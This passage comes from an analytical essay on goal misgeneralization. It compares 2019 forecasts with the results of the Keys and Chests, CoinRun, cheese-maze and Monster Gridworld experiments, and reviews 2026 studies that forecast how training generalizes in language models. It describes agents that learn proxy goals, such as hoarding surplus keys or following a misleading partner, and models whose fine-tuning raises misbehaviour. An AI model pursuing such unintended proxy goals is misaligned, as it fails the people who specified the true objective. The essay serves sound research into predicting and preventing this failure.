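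Another experiment more closely resembles the keys-and-chests task. The agent had to find a box, open it and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best ones favoured opening a box as well as eating, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness by itself. Under some others, the agent kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less.

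In these experiments the designers chose the reward, whereas the agent in Keys and Chests was never rewarded for collecting keys. The results therefore show that a proxy can be worth rewarding, but not that an agent will learn to pursue the proxy from the true reward alone. Singh and colleagues mention that an agent's learned predictions of reward can act as rewards themselves. This could explain how an agent acquires a proxy, though they distinguish it from the rewards they study.

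At each step, PPO computes a surprise, roughly the reward received plus the change in the critic's estimate of future reward. It credits each action with a weighted sum of the surprises that follow, in which a surprise *k* steps later has weight (γλ)^*k*, where λ is a training setting. Langosco and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so with γ at 0.999 a surprise 10 steps later has a weight of 59 per cent and one 50 steps later only 7 per cent. At first, opening a chest therefore does little to reinforce picking up a key 50 steps earlier. Once the critic has learned that an agent with a key usually opens a chest, its estimate should rise as soon as the agent takes the key, and that rise reinforces the pickup immediately. Nobody has published a test of whether the critic in this game behaved that way.

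In animals, a learned reward of this kind weakens unless the original reward often follows it. An agent whose training has stopped can't unlearn its attraction to keys, however many useless ones it collects.

### Barnett's forecast

Langosco and colleagues took the game from a proposal that Matthew Barnett published in 2019, a few days after Hubinger called for experiments of this kind. The agent automatically picks up any key it touches, and chests far outnumber keys during training.

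Barnett expected the agent to learn to collect as many keys as possible. Chests were so common in training that the agent would nearly always run into one on the way to the next key, so it would rarely need to look for them. If testers then made keys plentiful and chests scarce, Barnett expected the agent to spend all its time collecting keys and earn nothing.

Barnett also proposed testing this by comparing the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one that collected keys as efficiently as possible and one that opened chests as efficiently as possible, to see which it resembled more. The test would use a much larger maze than any used in training, so that an agent that collected many keys there would clearly have kept its skills.

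This nearly meets the standard for an advance prediction. Barnett named a goal, derived it from the training levels, and would have been wrong if the agent had gone straight to the chests. By the same reasoning, an agent trained with plentiful keys and scarce chests should learn to look for chests instead. But Barnett designed the game to produce this failure, which is easier than predicting what an agent will learn in someone else's game.

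One reader of the proposal thought the experiment was more likely to work if the agent had a memory and saw only the 5-by-5 area around it. An agent that saw the whole maze could more easily learn to go to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, a strategy that would also do well in the test. An agent with a narrow view would have to explore, and would learn to take every key it saw. If there were many keys, it would keep collecting them instead of looking for chests, though the reader guessed it would still open any chest it noticed.

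Rohin Shah made a similar forecast in a reply to Hubinger that he wrote just before reading Barnett's proposal. He thought the failure would be easiest to produce where an agent has to do X in order to do Y, and only Y earns reward. He expected the agent to learn to value both, so that if X later became much easier, it would do X and ignore Y. Unlike his forecasts about the green arrow, this one specifies which wrong goal the agent would learn.

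### Hubinger's two kinds of proxy

In what Hubinger called the side-effect case, pursuing a proxy also achieves the intended goal. For example, a robot that tries to sweep as often as possible also gets the room clean. In the instrumental case, the agent achieves the intended goal as a means to the proxy. A robot that tries to get as much dirt as possible into its dustpan has to clean the room to do so. Hubinger expected the side-effect case to appear first in experiments, because the instrumental case seemed to require an agent that could plan ahead. Shah found the dustpan example confusing, since putting dirt in the dustpan is what makes the room clean.

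Keys fit Hubinger's side-effect case, because collecting keys leads to open chests, at least when chests are plentiful, but opening chests doesn't produce keys. Langosco and colleagues list keys under "instrumental goals" because keys are useful for opening chests. This is nearly the opposite of what Hubinger means by "instrumental", so a reader who relied on the labels would wrongly count the experiment against Hubinger's expectation. The experiment supports that expectation, but only weakly, because none of the four original games clearly offered a proxy that was instrumental in Hubinger's sense.

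### What the agent did

When Langosco and colleagues reversed the training ratio of keys to chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

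| Forecast in 2019 | Result |
|---|---|
| Barnett: the agent will collect as many keys as it can | It went out of its way to collect surplus keys |
| Barnett: it will earn nothing when keys are plentiful | It earned much less than in training, but still opened chests |
| Shah: it will value both steps, then ignore the second | It seemed to value both, and did not ignore the chests |
| Reader: a limited view makes the failure more likely | It failed even though it saw the whole maze |

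Barnett picked the right object but overstated the effect. Shah described what the agent would value more accurately, but also expected it to give up on chests. The limited view might have made the hoarding worse, but the reader's point about it remains untested because the researchers didn't compare agents with different fields of view.

A reader of the first published results suggested instead that the agent collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. If so, the agent had learned to do things in an order that happened to suit the training mazes, and it would open every chest given enough time, unless it got stuck on its inventory.

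The published measurements aren't enough to settle this. Langosco and colleagues report no counts of keys collected or chests left unopened, and no comparison with hand-written agents. For this game they plot only the average return, which was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes.

### What a surplus key costs

Suppose a training maze has 3 keys and 6 chests, and the next key is always 8 steps away and the next chest 4. The test maze has 6 keys and 3 chests, and the next key is always 4 steps away and the next chest 8. Each chest gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.999.

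| Maze | What the agent does | Opens chests at steps | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 6 chests | Alternates between keys and chests | 12, 24, 36 | 2.929 |
| 3 keys, 6 chests | Takes every key first | 28, 32, 36 | 2.905 |
| 6 keys, 3 chests | Alternates between keys and chests | 12, 24, 36 | 2.929 |
| 6 keys, 3 chests | Takes every key first | 32, 40, 48 | 2.882 |

In the training maze the agent needs all three keys, so taking every key wastes no steps. Taking them all before opening any chest delays the first two rewards, but reduces the return by only 0.8 per cent. An agent that took every key and opened chests as it passed them would lose even less. Training therefore gives the agent almost no extra reward for learning when to stop collecting keys.

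In the test maze, the agent wastes 12 steps picking up three keys that it can't use, at 4 steps each. This reduces the return by only 1.6 per cent, because γ is so close to 1 that a delay of 100 steps would reduce it by less than 10 per cent.

Delay alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large fall in return. If the test mazes had about as many usable pairs of keys and chests as the training mazes, the agent must have left many chests unopened. It may have run out of time while collecting keys, got stuck trying to collect the keys displayed in its inventory, or lost its way, which would be a failure of skill. The average return doesn't show which of these happened.

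### A better measurement of hoarding

Abdel Sadek and colleagues supplied one of the missing measurements in their own version of the game. They recorded the average number of keys the mouse was carrying over the course of the test. Their test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse can use at most 3 keys. The training set-ups whose mice carried more keys were generally also the ones whose mice earned less from chests, as one would expect if hoarding caused the poor results.

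In this version, the failure again occurred even though the mouse could see the whole maze. Its input also showed the keys in the maze and the keys in its inventory on separate grids, so confusing the two probably does not explain its hoarding, though it may explain why the original agent chased the keys in its inventory.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues had a program check 21,600 orders for collecting three keys and opening three chests in each maze to find the highest possible return. The program amounts to Barnett's ideal chest-opening agent. They used it to choose training levels, but someone could also compare its route with the trained agent's. This would be more informative than counting keys, because even the best route sometimes includes a short detour to pick up several keys before the next chest.

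The researchers also trained some agents only on mazes with many keys and few chests. These agents did badly when keys were scarce and chests plentiful. By Barnett's reasoning, they should have learned to look for chests and neglect keys, which would produce this result. But the agents had never seen such mazes in training, so their skills may just have failed to carry over. The researchers report only the agents' returns, which aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

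### Frequency or scarcity

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because this proxy was "less sparse" than the reward for opening chests. But the game's rules limit how much less sparse it could be. Each opened chest uses up a key, so the difference between keys collected and chests opened is the number of keys the agent still holds. A trained agent seldom holds many, because chests are plentiful. The difference is probably larger early in training, when an agent that moves at random may often end an episode with an unused key.

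Barnett's argument relied on the scarcity of keys instead. The agent had to search for keys, while it came across chests along the way, so learning to find keys made more difference to its reward. This explains why the agent would learn to pursue keys in particular, even though it collected keys and opened chests about equally often.

If frequency determines which goal an agent learns, the best candidate is keys and chests together, since an agent reaches one or the other about twice as often as it opens a chest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the proxy this way, with a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. This combined goal also fits the original agent better than Barnett's goal of keys alone. The frequency account could have produced a good forecast, but the forecast someone actually recorded came from a different argument.

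### Shields and misleading partners

In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields after they had destroyed all the monsters. This closely resembles collecting surplus keys, because an agent can carry ten shields but has only five monsters to use them on.

The usefulness of shields explains this preference better than the frequency of rewards does. Apples give a reward immediately and shields never do, so an agent drawn to the most frequent rewards should have preferred apples. But monsters sometimes move twice in a turn, which makes them faster than the agent, and they can take points from an unprotected agent several turns in a row. While monsters are around, a shield can therefore save the agent more points than an apple gives it.

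Short episodes gave the agents little chance to learn that shields could become useless. Once all the monsters were gone, agents trained on longer episodes collected shields only about as often as an agent moving at random. Barnett's key collector had a similar gap in its training, which included no mazes with more keys than chests.

The frequency account better explains the agent that followed its partner to the wrong coloured spheres. That agent gained or lost reward only when it entered a sphere, but in training it could follow its expert partner at every step. The partner sometimes disappeared partway through a training episode, and the agent learned to remember the order of the spheres and continue alone. It still followed a misleading partner when there was one.

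Shah and colleagues mention that training also required the agent's network to predict its partner's relative position. The agent earned no reward for these predictions, but learning to make them changed the network's weights and probably made the partner's position easier to extract from the input. Someone relying on feature availability would therefore have made the same forecast. Researchers could test this explanation by removing the prediction task from training, provided the agent still learned to follow.

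A commenter in the forum discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* suggested that the agents in all of these examples got much sparser feedback about the true objective. This is plausible for the spheres but doesn't fit Monster Gridworld, where the agents ate some apples in training and earned an immediate reward for each one.

### Whether the simplest rule is the same

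Stefan and Julian explain the surplus shields by simplicity. They point out in *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* that collecting only apples or only shields fails in training. Collecting both is the simplest goal on their list that works there. But we would also expect agents to collect both if they came to value useful intermediate steps, so the agents' behaviour doesn't favour either explanation.

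The same problem arises in Keys and Chests. An agent that cared only about keys would open few chests in training, and one that went only to chests would have no keys to open them. "Take keys and visit chests" works well. So does "take one key for each remaining chest and ignore the rest", but that rule requires the agent to compare two numbers, which would bring no extra reward in training. Barnett also expected the agent to learn a simple goal, so even the original forecast relied partly on simplicity.

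An experiment could separate the accounts by changing how PPO assigns credit while keeping the mazes the same. If λ is 1, the later changes in the critic's estimate cancel out, apart from one estimate at the end of each batch of play, and an action gets credit only for rewards the agent later earns. The rise in the estimate when the agent picks up a key would then no longer provide early reinforcement. If that early reinforcement causes the hoarding, agents trained this way should hoard less or start later. The rule "take every key" would be just as simple as before, so its simplicity is no reason to expect a difference.

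## Where the accounts disagree and how much the cases can decide

Someone who knew only the training set-ups would have inferred the following goals from the accounts. "On record" means somebody published the prediction before the result.

| Account | CoinRun: moves right | Cheese always in the corner: goes to the corner | Yellow line: goes to the yellow gem | Keys and Chests: takes surplus keys |
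|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Does not choose | Does not choose | Does not choose | Does not choose |
| Simplicity: shortest rule for acting | Predicts the observed goal; not on record | Does not choose | Does not choose | Predicts the observed goal; not on record |
| Simplicity: simplest feature in the picture | Predicts another goal; not on record | Predicts another goal; not on record | Predicts the observed goal; not on record | Does not choose |
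| Simplicity: fewest parameters fixed | Does not choose | Does not choose | Does not choose | Does not choose |
| Feature availability | Predicts another goal; not on record | Predicts another goal; not on record | Predicts the observed goal; not on record | Does not choose |
| Reinforcement history | Predicts the observed goal; not on record | Predicts another goal; not on record | Does not choose | Predicts the observed goal; not on record |
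| Density of reward | Does not choose | Does not choose | Does not choose | Predicts the observed goal; on record in 2019, by a related argument |

No account predicts the observed goal in all four cases. Several cells in the table are judgement calls. For instance, nobody measured whether cheese is easier to extract from the picture than a corner. The parameter-counting row is empty only because nobody has compared the rival goals in these games. Barnett based the forecast about the keys on their scarcity, not on how often the agent collects them. The table leaves out the 2023 forecasts because they concerned a different maze agent and drew on several accounts at once.

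### Where the predictions differ

In CoinRun, accounts that rank what the network can see would have predicted that the agent would learn to pursue an object, either the coin or the end wall. Accounts that rank ways of acting would have predicted that it would learn to move in a particular direction, and the actor's behaviour supports them. But that behaviour doesn't show whether the agent moved right because "move right" is a short rule or because training had reinforced pressing right so often.

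One could separate these explanations by training an agent to collect coins in random places, then training it further with the coin always at the end. The agent should gradually stop seeking coins if agents drift towards the simplest rule that earns full reward, but keep seeking them if early reinforcement matters more. Brown and Young found something like the second outcome in their two-stage maze agents, which still valued features of their first target after a second stage in which those features were no longer rewarded. However, the second stage lasted only 3 million steps, and the features were colours and shapes, not directions.

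The yellow line is weaker evidence than it first seemed for any account that predicts a preference for colour over shape. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested more agents, they found that the outcome depended on which colour channels each agent had come to rely on. They also noticed that the original line and gem were slightly different shades of yellow.

Brown and Young's agents showed no general preference for colour or shape. The pictures were 128 pixels across, with 16-by-16-pixel squares, so the shapes were at least visible. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects to diamonds. In Brown and Young's fitted model, a feature's strength is roughly how fast an agent learns to value it. Crosses have a strength of 8.9, red 4.5, diamonds 3.5 and black 1.6. Black was also the colour of the maze walls,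 so anyone looking at the training pictures could have guessed that it would be weak. The order of the shapes is harder to guess, so a useful forecast requires measuring the particular objects involved.

In the cheese maze, the accounts disagree about whether the mouse has one goal or several, but this is partly a disagreement about how to describe the same behaviour. Brown and Young could summarize most of an agent's choices with a single score for each object, which sounds like one consistent set of preferences. Yet their forecasting model calculates such a score by adding a value for the object's colour to a value for its shape, and these sound like two separate influences. The accounts make different predictions only if they specify when an influence should grow or fade, for example as the distance between the cheese and the corner changes.

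The density and simplicity accounts both predict that an agent will take surplus keys. A designer could test them against each other by making each chest use up three keys instead of one. The agent would then collect keys about three times as often as it opened chests, so a preference for frequent rewards should make the hoarding worse. "Take keys and visit chests" would still be just as short a rule, so the simplicity account gives no reason to expect a change.

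### How hindsight inflates success

Each of the four experiments had two candidate goals, so random guessing would be right in all four cases 1 time in 16. An account whose terms were fixed in advance and that got all four right would therefore deserve some credit, but not much.

Now suppose that a defender of simplicity can wait for the results and then choose among three definitions. If the definitions are independent, and each is no better than guessing, the chance that at least one fits all four cases is

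1 − (15/16)³ ≈ 0.18

The defender does much better by choosing a new definition for each case. At least one of the three then fits any given case with probability 7/8, and the chance of accounting for all four is

(7/8)⁴ ≈ 0.59

Real definitions of simplicity overlap, which lowers these figures, but there are more than three of them. A defender who changes definitions from case to case can already explain three of the four results in the table, using the shortest rule for CoinRun and the keys and the simplest feature for the yellow gem. Low complexity in parameter space might well explain the mouse too, once someone measures it.

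The four cases are also weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because the same team produced them with the same algorithm, network design and suite of games. An account that happened to suit these networks could be right in all four cases for that reason alone.

Hindsight can enter a prediction through a numerical setting as well as a definition. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) predict how fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) will change a language model. They average the model's internal activity over the training data, multiply the average by a number, add it to the activity of the model before fine-tuning, and see how the answers change. They predicted that one model would name the panda as its favourite animal 25.8 per cent of the time, and after fine-tuning it did so 30 per cent of the time. But they tried multipliers between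 0 and 8 and reported the best result as the prediction. Someone making a real forecast would have had to choose the multiplier before knowing the outcome. Even with this freedom, they predicted 22 per cent for a preference for Ronald Reagan that rose to 98.4 per cent, and they predicted a rise in a preference for New York City that collapsed.

### Proxies that the experimenters built in

When Hubinger called for a demonstration of this failure in 2019, he warned that it could easily be trivial. If experimenters set up a second reward that exactly matches the first in training, he wrote, nobody should be very surprised when the agent follows the second. He wanted an environment natural enough to show that the problem isn't confined to artificial cases. But that conflicts with his other aim of making the likely proxies obvious enough to test for.

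The Procgen experiments mostly achieve the second aim. The experimenters chose to put the coin at the end of every level and the cheese in the corner of every maze. Friedl and colleagues call this "goal-environment ambiguity". The experiments show that agents can resolve the ambiguity wrongly, but they provide little evidence of how often it arises when nobody creates it on purpose.

The more serious problem for prediction is that the experimenters also supplied the list of candidate goals. Choosing between the cheese and the corner is much easier than picking out the corner from everything that correlates with reward in a maze. In a natural environment with a hundred plausible proxies, a theory that reliably eliminated ninety would be very useful, but with ten left it would still usually name the wrong goal. The existing experiments can't measure that partial success.

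### Results that nobody publishes

An agent that runs past a coin makes a more memorable video than one that collects a displaced coin as intended. When TurnTrout asked for forecasts about the cheese maze, the questionnaire included a note that researchers are less likely to share null results. The team promised to publish its findings whether or not they were impressive. Its members also wrote down their own predictions throughout the project to guard against hindsight bias.

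Suppose researchers train agents in ten environments, get the intended goal in six, and publish only the other four. A theory that always predicts that the agent will learn the proxy would be right in every published case, but in only four of the ten overall. Nobody knows how many unpublished cases there are in which the agent learned the intended goal.

Selection also weakens the calculation about guessing. If an experiment with one intended goal and one proxy was published as an example of goal misgeneralization, someone who simply names the goal the designer didn't want will always be right. This objection applies to every case except the yellow line, where neither goal was clearly the intended one.

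Some published work includes both outcomes. In the dish game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, standard training became fairly resistant to the wrong goal when the input marked the dish less prominently, so a theory that always predicts the proxy goal is wrong in that case. Pairs of results like this are more useful for comparing theories than another striking failure.

### The learned goal as an interpretation

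Researchers watched the agents and proposed descriptions of their goals, such as "moves right" and "goes to the corner". They sometimes replaced these descriptions later, as they did with "the end of the level" in CoinRun. The table presents the descriptions as if they were measurements.

The formal definitions also leave room for judgement. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define when behaviour is goal-directed, but not how low the reward must be for the agent to count as misgeneralizing. An agent that picks up 59 per cent of displaced coins by accident might or might not count as misgeneralizing, depending on the threshold.

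One question in the TurnTrout questionnaire was how likely the team was to conclude that the maze network contained at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner. One respondent wrote "conclude what you want" instead of giving a probability. This objection was reasonable, because the question was about the team's conclusion, and two teams could watch the same mouse and reach different conclusions.

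Research on language models has a similar difficulty with labels. The position paper *Position* (2026) calls for stronger evidence before researchers describe models as misaligned. In one of its experiments, models fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences gave answers that a standard test classified as misaligned 5.88 per cent of the time. An earlier study had reported 4.01 per cent for models trained on deliberately bad code. The paper interprets its result to mean that harmless data can cause the same problem, which may be true, but a similar score doesn't show that two models have learned the same thing.

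A forecaster can avoid much of this difficulty by predicting the agent's behaviour instead of naming its goal. For example, the prediction "The agent will be to the right of the wall after 50 steps" can be checked without deciding what the agent's goal is.

### A test that would settle more

A better experiment would start with a written list of candidate goals for each environment, including patterns of action as well as objects and places. Each candidate needs a behavioural test that distinguishes it from the others. The experimenters should also measure how often an agent passes each test by accident, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did with an invisible object.

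The forecasters would then take their measurements without seeing any agent trained on the ambiguous levels. They could measure availability with a classifier on the untrained network, and complexity with the learning speed or local learning coefficient of agents trained on each goal separately. For each account, they should commit to one measure and one rule for turning it into a probability.

The choice of environments matters as much as their number. People with no stake in any account should design the environments so that each account predicts the proxy in about half of them and the intended goal in the rest. Then nobody can do well by always expecting failure. The accounts' predictions should also differ as often as possible.

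With 20 such environments and two candidates in each, someone guessing would get 15 or more right about 2 per cent of the time. An account that is right 80 per cent of the time would reach 15 in about four attempts out of five. One that is right 70 per cent of the time would reach it only about 42 per cent of the time, so a moderately good account could easily fail. If an account is tested under three independent definitions, the chance that at least one reaches 15 by luck rises to about 6 per cent. Requiring 16 correct answers would bring that chance below 2 per cent.

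Each environment also needs many training runs that differ only in their random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained agent might not hold after retraining with another seed. Training an agent in their simplified maze takes 40 minutes on a graphics processor, so training with 100 seeds in each of 20 similar environments would take about 1,330 hours, roughly as long as training 33 agents in the original line maze. The 2,000 agents would still provide only 20 tests of a theory, because agents trained in the same environment share its peculiarities.

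If different seeds lead to different goals, a forecast should be a probability, and the Brier score is a standard way to grade it. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the agent follows the proxy and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that 70 of 100 agents follow the proxy. A forecast of 0.7 then scores

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

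A lower score is better. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25, while predicting the proxy with certainty scores 0.30, even though the proxy is the more common outcome. A forecaster therefore scores better by knowing how consistent the agents will be as well as which goal is more common.

Finally, the organizers should publish the plan before training and all of the results afterwards. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends this for behavioural experiments on language models. Researchers running those experiments can vary the prompt, the model, the random seed and the way they read the answers, but they usually report only one combination. Researchers who test game-playing agents have similar choices, such as the colours of the test objects.

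### Forecasts in recent studies

Brown and Young's study comes closest to this design. Their model's average error on held-out training histories was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for a forecast that gives every outcome the same probability. That forecast is a weak baseline because it gives a one-in-three chance that agents reach neither object. A version of the model that uses only the most recent training stage is a fairer baseline, and its error of 0.207 was still clearly higher than the full model's. The lowest possible error for any model that adds up separate values for colour and shape was about 0.125, so there was little room to improve within that approach.

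The model also identified the preferred object in 79 to 88 per cent of clear-cut pairs, depending on how Brown and Young treated episodes in which the agent reached neither. These figures come from the data used to fit the model, so they don't measure how well it forecasts new results. Because Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, they can't separate the model's errors from chance variation in training.

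Other recent forecasts concern large language models. Most predict a change in a general trait, such as honesty or a desire for power, rather than which of two equally rewarded goals a model will learn. They are still evidence of how well anyone can predict the effects of training on behavior in new situations.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used reinforcement learning to strengthen one trait at a time in three language models, then measured the effect on 23 other traits. The results of the same training on the other models predicted these side effects best, with a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relationship. Instructing the same model to show the trait, without any training, predicted them with a correlation of 0.52.

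Forecasts made without such results were much worse. Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the side effects of fine-tuning on examples, and its best correlation was about 0.35. They had it reason from several theories of generalization, but none did clearly better than asking for its open-ended intuition. The comparison shows that a general theory can add little when nobody has turned it into a measurement, though it doesn't test the accounts in the table.

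In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that measurements do help with prediction. They trained models to follow single values, such as those in Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude, and predicted the effect on other values. Predictions based on written descriptions of the values had a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effects. Predictions based on the model's internal activity as it acted on each value reached 0.45, about half of the 0.89 that a perfect forecast of this kind could reach. These models learned from examples and from pairs of better and worse answers, not from trial and error.

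*Alignment Forecasting* (2026), by Chen, Lee and colleagues, contains the largest set of scored forecasts, with more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on given data will make a particular kind of misbehaviour more common. The best system had a second AI model read the data, then combined its ratings with past results. When given one case where the misbehaviour increased and one where it didn't, this system ranked them correctly 80 per cent of the time. Leading language models given only a prompt did so 48 to 65 per cent of the time.

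The Brier scores are less encouraging. The misbehaviour increased in about 22 per cent of the test cases, so forecasting 22 per cent every time would score about 0.17, compared with 0.134 for the best system. When Chen and colleagues gave the same ratings to a language model and let it choose the probabilities, it ranked cases almost as well but scored 0.206, worse than the constant forecast. They haven't tested the method on reinforcement learning.

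*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) relates properties of the training environment to how well language agents trained by reinforcement learning succeed in other environments. Success rates alone can't distinguish an agent that has lost a skill from one that is pursuing a different goal, so the study doesn't show whether anyone could predict the goal an agent learns.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, come closer to the original problem. They first trained a small language model to behave like one of two characters, with about equal probability. The first character answered questions with one label and refused questions with a second label, and the other character did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions with the first label made the model adopt the first character almost every time. Its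 accuracy on questions with the second label fell from 40 per cent to zero, although the questions were the same. The outcome was predictable because the researchers had trained both characters into the model and the reward favoured one.

Their mathematics also covers ties, which is where most accounts of CoinRun have trouble. Suppose a model mixes several fixed policies, with probabilities *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, and training adjusts only the mixture. If policies 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward *r**, and the mixture as a whole earns *r̄* on average, the logarithm of *w*₁/*w*₂ grows at a rate of

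(*w*₁ − *w*₂)(*r** − *r̄*)

So whichever of the two candidate goals is more likely at the start increases its lead, though more and more slowly as the average reward approaches its maximum. A forecaster could therefore measure, before training, how often the model already acts on each goal. This suits language models, which can already behave in many ways before reinforcement learning begins. But a CoinRun agent starts from random weights and can't yet pursue any goal competently, so a forecaster would have to wait until both candidates had begun to appear during training.
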